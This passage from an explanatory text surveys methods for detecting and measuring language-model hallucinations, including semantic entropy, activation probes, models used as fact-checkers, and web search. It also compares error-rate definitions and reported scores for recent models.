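Both scores catch guesses among many plausible values. They raise false alarms when the model is sure of a fact but could word it in several ways. They also miss errors that the model gives a high probability, and post-training makes such errors more common. One experiment limited further damage by capping the gap that preference training rewards, but this did not undo the earlier harm.

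### Agreement between repeated answers

In an agreement check, a tester gives the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and measures how often the answers match. This would have caught DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays for Adam Kalai. The randomness is necessary because without it the model would give the same answer every time.

Semantic entropy refines this idea by comparing the meanings of answers. Farquhar and colleagues' method puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. It then computes −Σ p ln p, where p is each group's share of the probability. The table shows this calculation for ten equally weighted answers to a question about a city.

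| Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| "Paris" five times, "It's Paris" five times | 0 |
| Graz five times, Linz three times, Salzburg twice | 1.03 |
| Ten different cities | 2.30 |
| The same wrong city ten times | 0 |

Without the grouping, the first row would score 0.69 and look doubtful. The method's main weakness, shown in the last row, is that a fabrication the model repeats consistently scores the same as a well-known fact. If a model gives one wrong date a probability of 95%, all ten answers will match about 60% of the time, and asking more times won't help much.

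True answers can also differ. Someone who asks for a paper by a prolific scientist could get ten different titles, all of them real. Whether $412 million and $410 million count as the same answer depends on how much precision the reader needs. The method also takes about ten times as much computation to generate ten answers as to generate one, and the software must then compare them.

### Probes that read internal activity

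A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a model's internal states. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, used probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while a model was still writing. For each token, the probe computes:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the token's state at a layer about 95% of the way through the network, w is a learned list of weights and b is a learned constant. The function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens.

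To train the probes, the researchers asked models for long, detailed answers on many subjects, including court cases and the lives of famous people. Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web and marked each entity as supported or not. Because only the last digits may be wrong in a phrase such as "born in 2002", training began by scoring every token and gradually shifted to the highest-scoring token in each phrase.

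Obeso and colleagues also trained a stronger version that adds small sets of adjustable parameters, called *adapters*, to the model itself. The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B. Each score is the probability that a randomly chosen invented entity ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Method | Long general answers | Long medical answers | Short trivia answers |
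|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Simple probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The probes had a large advantage on long answers, including medical ones, which were not in their training data. One likely reason is that a model writing several paragraphs could say many true things next, so a low probability is weaker evidence of a guess. The advantage was smaller on trivia, where token entropy beat the simple probe for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.94 to 0.92.

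Semantic entropy scored 0.91 for that same post-trained Llama model, so the near-chance score in *The Alignment Paradox* does not hold for all post-trained models.

A simple probe takes almost no extra compute and doesn't change what the model writes, because it reads states the model has already computed. Adapters do change the model, but when Obeso and colleagues penalised departures from the original model's predictions, Llama 3.1 8B's output stayed nearly the same and the probe still scored 0.89. They also noticed that some adapters trained with little or no such penalty made the model more likely to admit uncertainty, although nobody had trained it to.

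Labelling the training answers accounts for most of the expense, and developers can share that work. A probe for a Mistral model did about equally well whether its training answers came from that model or from Llama 3.1 8B. Probes could also detect fabrications in text that another model had written, with scores typically only 0.02–0.04 lower. An outsider could therefore run an open model over text from a commercial one and probe the open model's states. But this method might wrongly flag facts that only the commercial model had learned, and the probes did do worse on text from larger models.

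### How far to trust a probe's warning

The best probe for Llama 3.3 70B caught 72% of the invented entities in long general answers, at a setting that wrongly flags 10% of real ones. If an answer contained 100 entities and ten were invented, the probe would flag about seven invented entities and nine real ones, so most of its warnings would be false. If 40 were invented, it would flag about 29 invented entities and six real ones. The probe is therefore more useful on an error-prone model than on an accurate one.

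The training labels are also imperfect. When Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in passages based on Wikipedia, their labelling system caught 729, or 81%, and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. A person who labelled 50 entities agreed with the system on 84% of them.

These labels are probably least reliable for obscure subjects. If a search found too little information to judge an entity, the researchers counted it as invented. A true detail about a little-known person could therefore be labeled invented because little about it appears online. The biographical questions concerned famous people, so the scores may not apply to obscure people.

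Some false claims contain no invented entity, as when ChatGPT gave Brian Hood the wrong role in a real scandal. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss such errors, though their probes flagged some false phrases as well as names. For Llama 3.3 70B, the probes also scored 0.86–0.88 at detecting wrong solutions to mathematics problems, which suggests that they detect something broader than unfamiliar names.

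In *HalluSAE*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) built a probe on the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of the raw state. They measured how far the features for false and true answers lay from the average for true ones. The gap between false and true answers was negligible in the early layers of Gemma 2 9B and rose sharply in the late ones. They then trained a classifier on the 100 features, out of 131,072, that most favoured wrong tokens over right ones. They report better detection than earlier methods on two sets of questions. This probe may have the same weakness as others, since an answer might lie far from the average true answer only because its subject is unusual.

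### Models as fact-checkers

Another check is to give a model a finished text and ask whether it contains a false claim. Qiu and colleagues planted errors in Wikipedia passages and in answers to factual questions, then asked 14 models to label each text as hallucinated, not hallucinated or uncertain. A correct label earned 1 point and "uncertain" earned half a point.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 84%, but most of the models scored between 50% and 70%. A model that answered "uncertain" every time would have scored 50%, so many of them did little better than that. Finding and correcting the exact words that were wrong was even harder.

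The researchers also wrote encyclopedia-style entries about entities that don't exist. On the English entries, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 often answered "uncertain", while some smaller models more often called the entries false. Those smaller models caught more of the invented entries, but the cautious answer is easier to defend, because a model that has never encountered a name can't tell from memory alone whether the person is fictional or just obscure.

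### When a model searches, and when it doesn't

Search lets a model answer without recalling the fact. The model writes a query in a set format, the software runs it, and the results become part of the text that the model continues. Some systems search for every question, while others leave the decision to the model.

The decision to search is another prediction shaped by post-training, and it can go wrong for the same reasons as the decision to abstain. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly credited Andrej Karpathy with writing a paper when features for familiar names suppressed its tendency to decline. If similar features influence the decision to search, a model will skip the search when asked for a rare fact about a familiar name, where a confident error is most likely. No experiment described here has traced the decision to search inside a model.

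A developer can set a rule for when to search instead of letting the model decide. Mallen and colleagues, who created PopQA, found that retrieved documents helped most with unpopular subjects, so they designed a system that retrieves documents only for those subjects. This reduces the number of searches, but the rule depends on the subject's popularity and ignores which fact is requested. The system might not search for the opening date of a famous bridge, even though models often get such dates wrong.

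Web search can reduce errors considerably. In OpenAI's 2025 charts for FActScore, the highest error rate was 37.7% without web access and 5.7% with it, although the chart with web access covered fewer of the models. However, everyone in that test has a Wikipedia page, so a reliable source is nearly always available.

### What goes wrong with sources

A search for a private company's revenue may find no figure. If the model gives one anyway, readers may trust it more because the answer includes links.

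When a company restates its revenue, a search can find two figures for the same year, both in genuine annual reports. An answer that gives one without labeling it as original or restated may mislead someone who needed the other, even though neither figure is invented.

**The wrong person.** If a footballer and a judge share a name, a search for it will probably return pages about the footballer, and the model may cite one in an answer about the judge. Adding the judge's court to the query would help, provided the model checks that each page is about the judge.

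Some sources are themselves invented. Brzozowski and Chung traced papers to nonexistent journals, and a search for one of those papers would return what looks like confirmation.

A source can also be real but irrelevant to the question. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 sometimes brings in scientific literature "with only shallow contextual relevance". A check that only confirms each reference exists would pass those citations.

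Models also misread what they retrieve, and other models often fail to notice. Qiu and colleagues planted faults in records of AI agents at work. In some records, the agent made the right search or tool call but then distorted or left out part of the result. The best model correctly judged 72% of the English records and 65% of the Chinese ones, lower than the best score on ordinary text.

### Three ways to count wrong answers

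Reports often calculate "hallucination rates" by dividing wrong answers by different totals. Suppose model A answers 100 questions, getting 90 right and guessing wrongly on the other 10. Model B gets 20 right, 20 wrong and abstains on 60. As a share of all questions, the rate is 10% for A and 20% for B. As a share of the questions each model didn't answer correctly, it is 100% for A and 25% for B.

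| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 10% | 20% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 100% | 25% |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 10% | 50% |

The first rate is how often users will get a false answer to this mix of questions. The second, which Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate, measures what the model does when it can't give the right answer. Someone deciding whether to believe an answer needs the last rate. Model A never abstains, yet its answers are much more reliable than model B's.

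A model's rank can depend heavily on which rate is used. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Claude Fable 5 came first on the AA-Omniscience net score but only 15th on avoiding wrong answers when it lacked the right one. It answered more questions correctly than any other model tested, but it often guessed at the rest.

### Error rates for recent models

To make recent results easier to compare, the table includes shares of all questions, calculated from the reported rates. The Claude rates come from Artificial Analysis, and the GPT-5.4 rates come from Aigazine, a news site that reported on Artificial Analysis's charts. The last row uses a newer and harder set of questions, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

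| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Wrong, of those not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | about 50% | about 45% | about 5% | 89% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 22.0% | 12.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 23.8% | 9.0% | 72.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, harder questions | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

Fable 5.2 gave wrong answers to about half as large a share of questions as Fable 5.1, even though its questions were harder.

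In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic gives Mythos 5.1 a net score of 57 on AA-Omniscience, slightly below Mythos 5 and above every other Claude model. It notes that Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 and so gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Fable 5.1 has identical parameters to Mythos 5.1, but its net score, calculated from the rates in the table, is 43. Anthropic used only the public questions, a small part of the full set. These were online before the model's training data ended in June 2026, so it could have learned some of the answers.

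Anthropic has also tested models on rare facts in other languages. One test covers 12 languages and draws on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when Google collected them. The summary *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model from April 2026, answered 12.1% of the test's questions wrong, the lowest rate among the models compared.

In OpenAI's tests resembling ordinary conversations, 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect and 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error, according to Aigazine. The rates for its predecessor, GPT-5.1 Thinking, were 1.5% and 8.8%. GPT-5.2's two rates are consistent, since a response with seven claims, each with a 0.8% chance of being wrong, has a 5.5% chance of containing an error. Both models' rates are far lower than those in the table, mainly because everyday questions are usually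 easier than those in AA-Omniscience.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on real conversations that users had flagged, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT 5.5*. These conversations should contain more difficult questions than ordinary use, so a higher error rate on them would not show that the model had become worse. For newer models, the best available comparison is again the AA-Omniscience net score, on which GPT-6 Astra had reached 44 by September 2026.

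In a recent test, Gemini 3.6 Flash gave made-up meanings for Jung and Gonen's invented terms in 42% of its replies. This rate can't be compared with those in the table, which come from questions that have right answers.

### A floor, or a choice between coverage and caution

Some of the remaining errors depend on how readily a developer lets a model guess. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the shares of right and wrong answers each rose by 1.8 percentage points. If the change came only from answering questions on which the older model abstained, the newer model got about half of those right. Whether that is an improvement depends on the penalty for an error.

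| Points lost for a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.4 | 67.2 |
| 1 | 43.4 | 43.4 |
| 3 | −0.6 | −4.2 |

The newer model is better for a quiz, equal to the older one at a penalty of 1, and worse for work in which an error does three times as much harm as a right answer does good. The real change was probably more complicated, since the newer model may also have learned more facts and forgotten others.

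More caution can't remove every error unless the model can tell which of its answers are wrong. Obeso and colleagues tested this by stopping Llama 3.3 70B whenever a probe's score passed a threshold and replacing the answer with an abstention. Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of SimpleQA questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lower thresholds made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing errors meaningfully also removed about half of the right answers. The researchers consider that loss too large for practical use.

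A better detector would catch more wrong answers without blocking more right ones. Suppose a model gives 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones. A detector that catches 72% of the wrong answers and mistakenly blocks 10% of the right ones leaves 54 right and about 11 wrong. One that catches 95% of the wrong answers and blocks the same share of right ones leaves 54 right and two wrong. The number of errors that remain at a given level of coverage therefore depends on how well the detector separates right answers from wrong ones. The lower bound in Theorem 3 doesn't determine that number, because it applies to a model that answers as often as its training text does.

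Errors that a model makes with high confidence are harder to remove. If a model assigns the same confidence to a wrong date as to Einstein's birthday, a confidence threshold strict enough to block the wrong date will also block many correct answers. A reliable source helps more with these errors than a stricter threshold.

How many right answers a model loses by declining to guess also depends on the kind of fact. A model that stops guessing strangers' birthdays loses about one right answer for every 364 wrong ones it avoids. The same is nearly true of exact revenue figures it has never learned. The decision is harder for facts a model has partly learned. It may be right about these half the time, so declining would withhold as many true answers as false ones.
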